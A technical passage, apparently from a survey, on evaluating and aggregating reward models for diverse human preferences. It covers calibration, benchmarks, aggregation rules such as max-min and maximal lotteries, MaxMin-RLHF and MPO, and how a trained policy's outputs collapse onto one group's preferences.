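Suppose a builder has five reward functions, each with weight 0.2, and everyone in the 80/20 population always picks the answer they value more. Between the two true answers, p* for the detailed one is 0.8.

| The five functions | p̂ for the detailed answer | Error on this pair | Average error over all six pairs |
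|---|---|---|---|
| Four like detail, one likes brevity | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Three like detail, two like brevity | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| All five like detail | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.013 |

The collapsed set and the set that gives the smaller group too much weight have the same error, so the builder has to check whether that group has too little weight or too much. The error can also be small, since leaving out a group of 5% adds only 0.0025 on a pair that divides it from everyone else.

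Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of functions can be enough. If K functions copy the preferences of K people drawn at random, the expected error is at most 1/(4K), so some set of K functions has an error no larger than that. But a random draw can miss minorities. Five people drawn from the 80/20 population include nobody from the smaller group 33% of the time, and the expected error of the five functions on the divergent pair is 0.032, not much better than the 0.04 of complete collapse.

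The measured error also includes noise from having few annotators. With n annotators per pair, chance differences between the observed share and p* add p*(1 − p*)/n to the expected error. On the divergent pair with four annotators, a perfect set would have an expected error of 0.04 and a collapsed one 0.08. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(n − 1) from each pair's error, where s is the observed share, removes this bias on average. The correction requires at least two annotators per pair.

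Halpern and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets with several labels per pair. They trained eight reward models one after another from Llama-3-8B, each on the error left by the previous ones, and adjusted the weights after each step. Their benchmark was the lowest error that any single reward function could reach, the error of always siding with the majority. On all four datasets, two to four reward models beat this benchmark on held-out prompts, and the gains levelled off at about six.

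Even a useless set of functions can beat the benchmark. If a share m of people side with the majority on a pair, the best single function has an error of (1 − m)². A set made of one function and its exact reverse, each with weight one half, gives every pair a p̂ of 0.5 and has an error of (m − ½)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − m, so this useless set has the lower average error on any dataset where the average majority share is below 75%.

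| Dataset | Who voted | Votes per pair | Average majority share | Useless set against the best single function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4.0 | 63% | Better by 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | Better by 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | Worse by 0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | People | 7.6 | 84% | Worse by 0.09 |

On MultiPref, then, a model can beat the best single function without learning anything about people. The Reddit result is the most convincing of the four, but it comes from the smallest dataset, which is also the one where the fitted reward models were most alike. A fairer test would add the 50% prediction as a second benchmark.

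To check that their reward functions were not copies of one another, Halpern and colleagues also had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five functions all selected neutral answers that varied in length and emphasis. So reward functions may differ more on style than on opinion, at least when one starting model writes all the candidate responses.

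Another weakness of pairwise calibration as a test for collapse is that it treats inconsistency as disagreement. In the running example everybody values truth at 3, but occasional slips give the false answer 5% of the votes. A perfectly calibrated set would therefore need to put 5% of its weight on reward functions that prefer falsehood, even though nobody in the population does. The definition avoids the problem by assuming that each person has a fixed preference on every pair.

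The other weakness is that calibrated functions need not match any real group, since different mixtures can produce the same shares. Halpern and colleagues define an outlier as a reward function that disagrees with people much more often than the best single function does, and prove that removing outliers adds only limited error. In the running example, the function for the 20% who prefer brevity disagrees with people four times as often as the function for the 80%. If the calibration is perfect and the threshold is three times the lowest disagreement rate, the brevity function is an outlier. A builder should therefore check what an outlier prefers before removing it, because it may represent the minority.

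A single model can pass other calibration tests. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2024) evaluates reward models by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares that confidence with how often the predictions are right. If everyone prefers the first answer in one pair and 60% do in another, a model that predicts 80% for both has no expected calibration error, although each prediction is off by 20 points. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model judges to predict the share of people who prefer each response. Its best reported mean squared error with Gemma-2-9B was 0.0764, a typical miss of about 28 points. Even a judge that predicted every share exactly could be unable to predict what any particular person prefers.

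### Recovery of planted groups

A builder can test a fitting method on simulated annotators, since their true groups are known. The usual score for agreement between the true and the fitted groups is the adjusted Rand index. It looks at all pairs of people and counts

- S, the pairs who are together in both groupings,
- A, the pairs who are together in the true groups,
- B, the pairs who are together in the fitted groups, and
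- T, all pairs.

Chance alone would give E = A × B / T pairs together in both. The index is

(S − E) / (½(A + B) − E),

which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random assignment. The labels of the groups do not matter, only who is with whom.

Suppose 100 annotators belong to groups of 80 and 20. If the method puts everyone in one cluster, 80% of people are placed correctly, but the index is 0. If it gives half of the smaller group its own cluster and leaves the other half with the majority, then S = 3,250, A = 3,350, B = 4,050 and T = 4,950. That gives E = 2,741 and an index of 0.53, although 90% of people are placed correctly. Like overall accuracy, the share of people placed correctly can be high even when the method misses much or all of the smaller group.

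The clustering test by Chakraborty and colleagues, described earlier, would score 1. Poddar and colleagues planted reward functions instead of group memberships, simulating annotators with four bell-shaped reward functions. They found that VPL recovered the separate peaks, whereas a single reward model averaged them and distributional preference learning produced only a wide spread.

These successes are weak evidence that a method can find real groups, because planted groups are easy to find. The simulated choices may even come from the same formula that the method assumes. But a method that can't find clear groups is unlikely to find blurred ones.

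A planted test is more useful if the builder makes it harder step by step. They can reduce the size of one group, the share of divergent pairs, and the number of labels per person, each until the method no longer finds the group. This shows the smallest group the method can find with a given amount of data. The builder should also run the test with no planted groups. A mixture with K = 2 will still return two clusters, and the test then shows how large a difference between them can arise by chance.

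The true groups among real annotators are unknown, but the builder can check whether the fitted groups are stable. One way is to cluster people on half of their comparisons, cluster them again on the other half, and compute the index between the two results. A low value means the clusters are mostly noise. A high value is weaker evidence of real preference groups, because clusters that follow prompt topics can also be stable unless everyone judged the same prompts.

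### Comparison with a surveyed population

Surveys record what a population thinks, without any need for comparisons of responses. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives a reward model a multiple-choice survey question with each possible answer in turn, and converts the scores into a distribution:

P(answer c) = e^r(c) / (the sum of e^r over all the answers).

Under the Plackett-Luce model described earlier, this is the probability that a person with these rewards would choose c. Elle then compares the resulting distribution with the distribution of respondents' answers. To calculate alignment, Elle divides the distance between the two distributions by the largest possible distance, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over questions. For ordered answers, the distance is how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

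Elle applied this to seven open reward models, using 493 American opinion-poll questions and conversations from PRISM. The models' alignment with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Alignment varied more between models than between demographic groups, but the order of the groups was similar across models. On the poll questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 overall and 0.91 for income groups. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting a model to take a group's perspective did not remove the differences.

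A reward model can have a high alignment score without matching the population's opinions. Suppose a question has four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and half the population gives each extreme answer. A reward model that scores all the answers equally gives each a probability of 25%, and its alignment is 0.83. If the model instead divided its probability between the two middle answers, which nobody chose, its alignment would still be 0.67. A builder should therefore report the score of the equal distribution as a baseline. This baseline would also help explain the ranking of groups, because any model with fairly flat scores will be closer to groups whose answers are spread out than to groups with extreme views. Elle found that groups with more extreme political ideologies did rank worse.

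The survey test detects a model whose opinions lean far from the population's, but it does not detect collapse itself. A single reward function could assign two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, matching a population split 80/20, while giving every user the same scores. For a mixture of reward functions, the builder can compute each function's distribution over answers and check whether it resembles the answers of some set of respondents. A model that gives a stated opinion a high reward may not do the same for long responses that express it.

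### Error bars, ceilings and the choice of groups

A test set may contain too few comparisons from a small group to show whether the model predicts that group's preferences. A group that makes up 5% of a 1,000-comparison test set supplies 50 comparisons. If the model is right on 60% of them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from 46% to 74%, which is compatible with both guessing and a good model. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 370 comparisons from that group.

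Even these figures assume independent comparisons. If five people each supplied ten comparisons, and the model's successes on the same person's comparisons have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens from ±14 to ±19 points. The builder should compute the interval by resampling whole people rather than single comparisons.

Age, gender and country are easy to record, but preference groups may cut across them, so measuring accuracy by demographic group can miss a collapse. Suppose 25% of younger users and 15% of older users prefer brief answers, the rest prefer detailed ones, and the reward model has collapsed onto detail. If everyone chooses consistently, the model's accuracy on pairs where the two preferences conflict is 75% for younger users and 85% for older users, but 0% for users who prefer brevity. A table by age would show only the 10-point gap. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators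 who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Demographic results can show whether a model serves some social group worse, which is a separate question that may matter for its own sake.

**Inconsistent people.** In the running example, a model that knew every user's exact rewards would predict only 90% of choices, because people do not always choose what they value more. Repeated labels give an estimate of this ceiling. If people make the same choice both times on a share R of repeated comparisons, and the two choices are independent, the highest possible accuracy lies between R and ½(1 + √(2R − 1)). For R = 0.79, the ceiling is between 79% and 88%. An accuracy of 75% would then be close to the best possible. People who remember their first choice will repeat it more often, which makes the estimated ceiling too high.

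**Simulated annotators.** A simulated user applies one rule to every pair, while a person may care about many things, have no opinion on some pairs and change their mind. VPL predicted about 75% of simulated choices in Poddar and colleagues' test with two users, and 58% of real users' choices in the benchmark described next. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of simulation, but a builder should expect much lower accuracy with real users.

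### Results on real people

The most direct benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, uses people's own choices. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built it in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* from the choices of 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and 723 participants in PRISM. They kept only users with at least five pairs of answers, questions that a language model judged suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. The median user supplied 7 pairs in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM.

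The paper's own method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model explain a user's past choices, write a description of the user, and keep the explanations and examples that help predict the user's other choices. A language-model judge then uses the description and examples to make its predictions. GPO, another method in the comparison, trains a small model to predict a group's choices from examples of its earlier choices. The table shows accuracy with language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%.

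| Method | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that knows nothing about the user | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 52.1% | 55.2% | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| GPO | 55.3% | 56.5% | 53.9% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 56.7% |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 points on PRISM and 4 to 6 on Chatbot Arena, which had only 89 test users. Most differences in the last two columns are therefore within these margins.

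A single Bradley-Terry model with no information about the user scored 62% to 64% on PRISM, better than VPL, PAL and GPO. The comparison is not quite fair, because the single model trained on more data, including pairs that the filters had removed from the benchmark. Even so, the results on these users do not yet justify the extra complexity of VPL, PAL and GPO. The single model's score also shows that users did not have opposing preferences on all the remaining pairs, even though Ryan and colleagues had selected them for controversy. Language-model judges may disagree about pairs of similar quality as well as pairs that divide people.

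Demographic information helped little. Judges scored 54% to 55% with PRISM participants' demographic details and 52% to 54% without them, and the largest judge did slightly worse with them.

Later benchmarks give similar results, although they measure something else. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of personalised answers, and the models' scores had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. The stronger language-model judges, including GPT-5.4, did about as well. The reward models were small (two of the three had about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters), so larger ones might do better. However, even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The ratings came from annotators, although the paper argues that the user should ideally be the judge.

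*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a different benchmark from Ryan and colleagues', despite the similar name. It contains 2,830 cases, each with a preferred and a rejected answer constructed for the benchmark. Five people checked the answers for accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and harmlessness, and a final reviewer checked them again. A benchmark built this way can measure whether a reward model follows the criteria intended for a user, but not whether real users would make the same choice.

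### What to report

Besides the disclosures that *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* asks for, a report on a reward model that is meant to represent several groups should state:

- how the builder defined the groups, and each group's share of the training and test data
- the accuracy for each group, with the number of people and comparisons behind it and an interval that allows for several comparisons from one person
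- how many test pairs are divergent, how the builder chose them, and the best score that a model without user information could reach on them
- the accuracy after replacing each user's information with another user's
- the calibration error, if there are several votes per pair, with the number of annotators and the error of predicting 50% everywhere
- whether people or AI systems made the choices, and how often people repeated their own answers
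- the smallest planted group that the method recovered, and what it found when there were none.

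## Turning several groups' rewards into one policy

Even with a good reward function for each group, a developer who wants one system to serve everybody must decide what it does when the groups want different things. An aggregation rule is a way of turning the groups' rewards into one choice or one policy. A developer who trains on a single reward model already applies such a rule, the Borda count, perhaps without meaning to. With separate reward functions, the developer can choose a different rule.

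### The same rewards under different rules

Take a question with three true answers, and assume for now that both groups' values lie on the same scale.

| | Detailed answer | Summary | Short answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the majority (80%) | 10 | 7 | 2 | |
| Value to the minority (20%) | 0 | 5 | 10 | |
| Weighted average | 8.0 | 6.6 | 3.6 | Detailed |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Detailed |
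| Max-min | 0 | 5 | 2 | Summary |
| Weighted product | 0 | 6.5 | 2.8 | Summary |
| Proportional lottery | 80% | 0% | 20% | Detailed four times in five |

The summary's weighted average is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. The Borda row gives each answer's share of wins against the other two, assuming people always pick the answer they value more. The weighted average and Borda both choose the detailed answer, which is worth nothing to the minority. Max-min picks the answer whose value to its worst-served group is highest. The summary's weighted product is 7^0.8 × 5^0.2 ≈ 6.5. Economists call this kind of rule Nash welfare, and it rejects the detailed answer because that answer's zero value to the minority makes the whole product zero.

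Halpern and colleagues use a simpler case to show how maximising the product differs from maximising the average. One response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but the product is higher for the first response (2 × 2 = 4) than for the second (3 × 1 = 3). A developer with one anonymous comparison per person cannot apply such a rule reliably, for the reason given earlier.

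A policy can also mix answers, which changes some of the results. Giving the summary 80% of the time and the short answer 20% of the time gives each group an average reward of 6, so it beats the summary alone by the max-min standard. The mixture with the highest weighted product is two-thirds summary and one-third detailed answer, which gives the majority an average of 8 and the minority 3.3. Mixing never improves the weighted average, because a mixture's weighted average cannot exceed that of the best answer in it.

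Max-min ignores group size, so it would still choose the summary if the minority were 1% of users. This protects small groups, but it also lets any reward function that the fitting procedure produced from noise block a policy. A builder who uses max-min therefore needs stronger evidence that each group exists than one who weights groups by size.

### Rewards without a common zero

Fitted rewards do not support the table's assumption that a 5 for one group means the same as a 5 for the other. Predicted choices depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of those predictions. But it can change the max-min choice, as these three versions of the minority's rewards show.

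| Minority's rewards (detailed, summary, short) | Value to the worse-off group | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 0, 5, 2 | Summary |
| 10, 15, 20 | 10, 7, 2 | Detailed |
| −10, −5, 0 | −10, −5, 0 | Short |

These versions predict the same result for every comparison, yet each makes a different answer win. The weighted product has the same weakness, since adding 10 to the minority's rewards also changes its choice to the detailed answer. The weighted average's choice stays the same, because adding a constant to one group's rewards raises every answer's average by the same amount.

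The weighted average depends instead on the size of each group's gaps. If the minority's rewards were three times as large, the averages would be 8, 8.6 and 7.6, and the summary would win. The Bradley-Terry model sets a scale, since a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward answer, but that scale measures how consistently people choose, not how much the outcome matters to them. A group with many careless annotators gets smaller fitted gaps and so less influence. Large gaps are also hard to measure, because the preferred answer gets 99.3% of the votes at a gap of 5 and 99.995% at a gap of 10.

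Builders deal with this by normalising each group's rewards before comparing them. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, note that earlier methods subtract each group's lowest reward, or subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Their own method subtracts

β log E[e^(r/β)],

where the average E runs over responses from the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. Another option stretches each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1. The welfare bounds that Halpern and colleagues survey also assume rewards within that range. The next table applies all four to the example, with β = 1 and a starting model that gives each answer equally often.

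| Normalisation | Majority's rewards | Minority's rewards | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the lowest | 8, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 10 | The worst answer is equally bad for each group |
| Stretch to 0–1 | 1, 0.63, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | The best and worst answers are worth the same to each group |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the spread | 1.1, 0.2, −1.3 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | Groups are equally satisfied on average and care equally |
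| Subtract β log E[e^(r/β)] | 1.0, −2.0, −7.0 | −8.9, −3.9, 1.1 | Equal losses, measured from a policy of the group's own, matter equally |

Max-min picks the summary under all four methods, and it still would if any constant were added to the minority's raw rewards. But the methods can disagree. Suppose the builder adds an insulting answer that nobody wants to the candidates, worth −10 to the majority and −2 to the minority. Subtracting the lowest reward now gives the short answer 12 for both groups, so it beats the summary, which has 7 for the minority. Stretching to 0–1 also switches to the short answer, while the other two methods still pick the summary. A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to find the worst, so the result depends on which ones the builder sampled.

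Wang and colleagues subtract from each group's score the highest score that any policy could reach for that group, where a score is reward minus penalty. The difference measures the group's loss from not having a policy of its own, and max-min makes the largest of these losses as small as possible. This avoids the problem of the worst answer, but it still compares the size of one group's losses with another's. Someone has to judge whether that comparison is fair, because pairwise choices provide no evidence about it.

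### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a single reward function fitted to pooled data must misrepresent unusual groups, and proposed max-min training as a remedy. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, has these steps:

1. Fit a reward model to each group with the EM procedure described earlier.
2. Estimate the current policy's average reward under each model.
3. Find the group with the lowest average.
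4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 3 of the published algorithm compares the groups' average rewards without first putting them on a common scale. If the minority's reward model gave rewards 10 units higher, as in the second version above, the algorithm would choose the majority in every round and never train on the minority's reward. An implementation should normalise the rewards before comparing them.

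Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on their film-review task, and the trained model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. They then tested it on Tulu2-7B with three pairs of directly opposed preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained system won against the untrained Tulu2-7B, first by the majority's standard and then by the minority's. In the max-min column, the two groups were the same size.

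| Opposed preferences | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise or informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training did better than a single reward in every row, for both groups. Compared with the 10:1 column, it raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their two reward models to equal groups, so this comparison changes both the objective and the balance of the data. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and there the second group gains 8 points in the first row and 2 to 3 points in the others.

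If a judge looked only at whether an answer was simple or expert, the two win rates would add up to 100%, because any gain by one standard would be an equal loss by the other. At 10:1 they add up to 100%, 100% and 101%, so the single reward seems to have moved the system towards one group and away from the other. The sums are about 108% with equal groups, and 118%, 111% and 113% with max-min. Much of the advantage of max-min therefore seems to come from qualities that both groups like.

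The evidence is thin, however. Each figure is based on 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. Averaged over the three rows, the smaller group's win rate is 57% with max-min and 45% with the 10:1 reward, a difference of about two standard errors if the judgements are independent. GPT-4 also acted as both the annotators and the judge, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would rate the answers.

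### Mixing policies that already exist

MaxMin-RLHF needs a long reinforcement learning run, and a change in the groups means another one. Wang and colleagues avoid this with Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), which starts from policies already trained for one group each. They prove that the best policy for their normalised max-min objective is a weighted product of those policies:

π(a) is proportional to π₁(a)^λ₁ × … × π_K(a)^λ_K.

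The weights λ₁ to λ_K add up to 1. The best weights minimize the sum of this product over all responses, which happens when the policies overlap least. The result holds only if every policy started from the same model and was trained with the same β.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the majority's own policy gives the detailed answer 95% of the time, and the minority's gives the short answer 99% of the time. The best weights are 0.52 and 0.48. The combined policy gives the summary 45% of the time, the short answer 35% and the detailed answer 20%. The majority's policy gives the summary only 5% of the time and the minority's only 0.7%, but it is the most likely answer in the weighted product because each policy gives it a higher probability than the other group's favourite. Choosing one of the two policies at random for each question would rarely produce the summary.

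MPO finds the weights by starting with equal ones and repeatedly sampling a prompt and several of the starting model's responses to it. It estimates which weights would shrink the sum, adjusts the weights by multiplication so that they stay positive, and averages them over the run. A developer who has already fixed the weights can skip this step. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would instead maximise the weighted average and give the detailed answer 79% of the time.

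Wang and colleagues tested MPO on LLaMA 3.2-3B with two objectives, sentiment and conciseness, and on Qwen 2.5-7B with three objectives for a helpful assistant. They report results comparable to or better than those of MaxMin-RLHF, with much less computation. This saving assumes that the single-group policies have already been trained. The product in the theorem is over whole responses, but language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the token probabilities and rescaling at each step is easy, but it generally produces a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

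### Lotteries from social choice theory

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers rules that need no common scale because they use only who prefers what. One is the maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mixture. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers in these orders:

- detailed, summary, short
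- summary, short, detailed
- short, detailed, summary.

Two-thirds of people prefer the detailed answer to the summary, two-thirds prefer the summary to the short answer, and two-thirds prefer the short answer to the detailed one. Whichever single answer is chosen, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. The maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time.

In the 80/20 example, the maximal lottery gives the detailed answer every time, because that answer beats each of the others. So although maximal lotteries settle cycles, they do not protect minorities. They do well on average reward, though. Halpern and colleagues report that with one comparison per person, the maximal lottery's worst case reaches the limit mentioned earlier, a ratio of about s/2, where s measures how decisively people choose.

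Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. It trains a model of pairwise preferences instead of a reward function, then trains the policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent, usually by playing against earlier versions of itself. Adding an exact copy of a response does not affect a maximal lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is, so reworded answers are a problem for this rule, as they are for the Borda count.

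The proportional lottery protects minorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) infers the groups' shares from pairwise comparisons and trains a policy in proportion to them. But the comparisons may not determine those shares, because a 20% minority whose preferences are exactly opposite to the majority's can produce the same votes as a 40% group with no preference. A proportional policy should give the minority its favourite answer a fifth of the time in the first case, but in the second case nobody prefers that answer.

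Proportionality also has a drawback even when the shares are right. The lottery never gives the summary, which is everyone's second choice. The lottery is worth 8.4 on average to the majority and 2 to the minority, while the summary is worth 7 and 5. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* lists extending the method to lower-ranked preferences as future work. A minority user also gets an answer of the wrong length four times in five. Proportionality makes more sense for questions such as "recommend a film", where people see many answers and value variety, than for questions where each person needs one good answer.

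### When people gain by misreporting

The choice of rule affects whether people have a reason to answer honestly. In an earlier example, one group gained by lying under the Borda count, a weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Another group may lie in response, which distorts the fitted reward further.

Suppose the majority in the three-answer example is only 60%. With honest comparisons, the detailed answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the summary 50% and the short answer 40%. Now suppose the 40% who like short answers falsely choose the summary over the short answer every time.

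| Reports | Detailed answer | Summary | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Minority ranks the summary above the short answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Majority also ranks the short answer above the summary | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The lie makes the summary win, which gives the minority 5 instead of 0. If the majority also lies in response, the detailed answer wins again, but the fitted reward now ranks the summary last, although nobody thinks it is the worst answer. A policy trained on that reward would avoid the best available compromise.

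The lie in the table requires 40% of annotators to act together, and paid annotators who never use the system have little reason to do so. Users who rate a product they depend on have a stronger motive, and an organised campaign can tell its members to reject a certain kind of answer whenever they see one. Coordinated lying is therefore a greater concern for developers who train on user ratings than for those who hire annotators.

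Under a weighted average of fitted rewards, a group instead gains influence by never choosing against its preference, because perfect consistency inflates the gaps between its fitted rewards. Changing the rule does not generally remove the incentive to misreport. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks one winner from rankings of three or more possible winners sometimes lets a voter gain by lying, unless one voter always decides. A lottery that draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer avoids this, because a false report can only replace the favourite with something the person likes less.

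### How a policy collapses when its reward does not

A developer can choose a fair rule, represent every group correctly and still end up with a system that gives everyone the same answer. This is output collapse, and the usual training objective can cause it because its optimal policy weights each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Suppose 60% of votes favour a detailed answer over a short one. The fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the policy gives the detailed answer 60% of the time. With the same reward model and β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the detailed answer appears 98% of the time.

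| Starting model (detailed/short) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 |
| 90/10 | 93/7 | 95/5 | 99.8/0.2 |
| 10/90 | 14/86 | 20/80 | 86/14 |

The lower rows show that a β that works for one starting model can fail for another. If the model already writes detailed answers 90% of the time, even β = 1 leaves the short answer a probability of only 7%. Builders should also check whether a paper's β is the weight used here or its inverse. Halpern and colleagues use the inverse, so a larger β in their formula makes the policy more extreme.

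Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this problem preference collapse when it reduces a minority's share to almost nothing. They stress that it occurs even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the usual penalty with another measure of distance from the starting model does not remove it. When they sampled two responses to each prompt in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one of them almost all the probability, while the reward model was much less certain. They suspect that length is responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which usually makes a long response far less likely than a short one.

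### Training a policy to match preferences

Xiao and colleagues asked which regulariser, a term added to the reward during training, would make the policy reproduce the reward model's own probabilities, so that π(a) is proportional to e^r(a). They derived it as follows:

1. The policy maximises the sum over responses of π(a) (r(a) + R(π(a))), where R is the unknown regulariser.
2. At the maximum, r + R(π) + π R′(π) has the same value for every response.
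3. If the policy matches, then r = log π + a constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + a constant.
4. The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π, plus terms that do not affect the best policy.

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its responses are. Matching therefore requires training on reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no term that depends on the starting model. In the 60/40 example, the trained policy then splits 60/40 regardless of the starting model.

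The method fails when applied directly to language. Nearly all possible token strings are meaningless, and a reward model that was not trained on them may still give them moderate scores. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, token by token, and high values usually mean gibberish. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold, and apply the ordinary penalty to the rest.

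The measure of success was the divergence between the trained model's probabilities on pairs of responses and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The modified method lowered it from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These are real improvements, but the Llama result is still far from a match. A model that was certain of one response in each pair would score 1.57 if the reward model gave that response a probability of only 21%. The trained Llama model also wrote longer responses, averaging 254 tokens compared with 108 after ordinary training. Its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is meant to raise it.

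Even perfect matching does not reproduce the groups' shares when there are more than two answers. If a single reward model learns from the 80/20 population's votes on the three answers, the matching policy gives the detailed answer 66% of the time, the summary 25% and the short answer 9%, although the short answer is the favourite of 20% of the population. Matching also reproduces mistakes. If a true answer's reward is 3 higher than a false one's, a matching policy gives the false answer 5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues require matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer, so a builder needs a way to recognise such prompts.

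### Collapse during optimisation and retraining

The formula for the best policy describes where training should end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens on the way, when training maximises expected reward alone. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, they show that log(p_i/p_j) changes at the rate

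p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's current average reward. Each outcome's current probability multiplies its own update, so common outcomes gain faster. Suppose two equally good answers have reward 1 and probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad answer has reward 0 and probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. The more common good answer pulls away from the other, although nobody prefers it.

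This collapse does not always happen, though Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable. If all outcomes have the same reward, every a is zero and the probabilities do not change. Their equation also does not apply when the objective includes a penalty or an entropy term, and at β = 1 the 60/40 policy above is stable.

Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The policy then settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the policy from ordinary training put most of its probability on one region. Training with the corrected reward found all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the distance fell by less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

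This remedy suits tasks with a meaningful reward scale, but rewards learned from preferences have no fixed zero. Rewards of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%, but adding 10 to both, which leaves the predicted choices unchanged, gives 54% and 46%. The method also estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of samples. Long answers are almost never identical, so they would all have the same count, and the correction would do nothing unless the builder first sorted them into types.

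Errors in the reward model can also cause a loss of variety. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss in image generators to biases in the reward model, such as higher scores for glossy pictures. In one case, an image that was supposed to be minimalist scored high despite being oily and over-rendered. Their method first learns a correction to the reward while the generator stays fixed, then trains the generator on the corrected reward. To measure variety, they built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, divided equally among identity, style, layout and tone. A larger β or an entropy term would not address this cause, because the reward itself favours one style.

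Developers increasingly train models on the selected outputs of earlier models, and the selection can cause collapse too. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a loop in which a model writes many candidates, a reward function picks one with probability proportional to e^r, and the next model trains on the picks. Earlier work had shown that with one reward function the loop ends at that function's favourite outputs. Falahati and colleagues instead choose between two reward functions at random each time, using r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. With many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of an output x by

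q e^r₁(x) / Z₁ + (1 − q) e^r₂(x) / Z₂,

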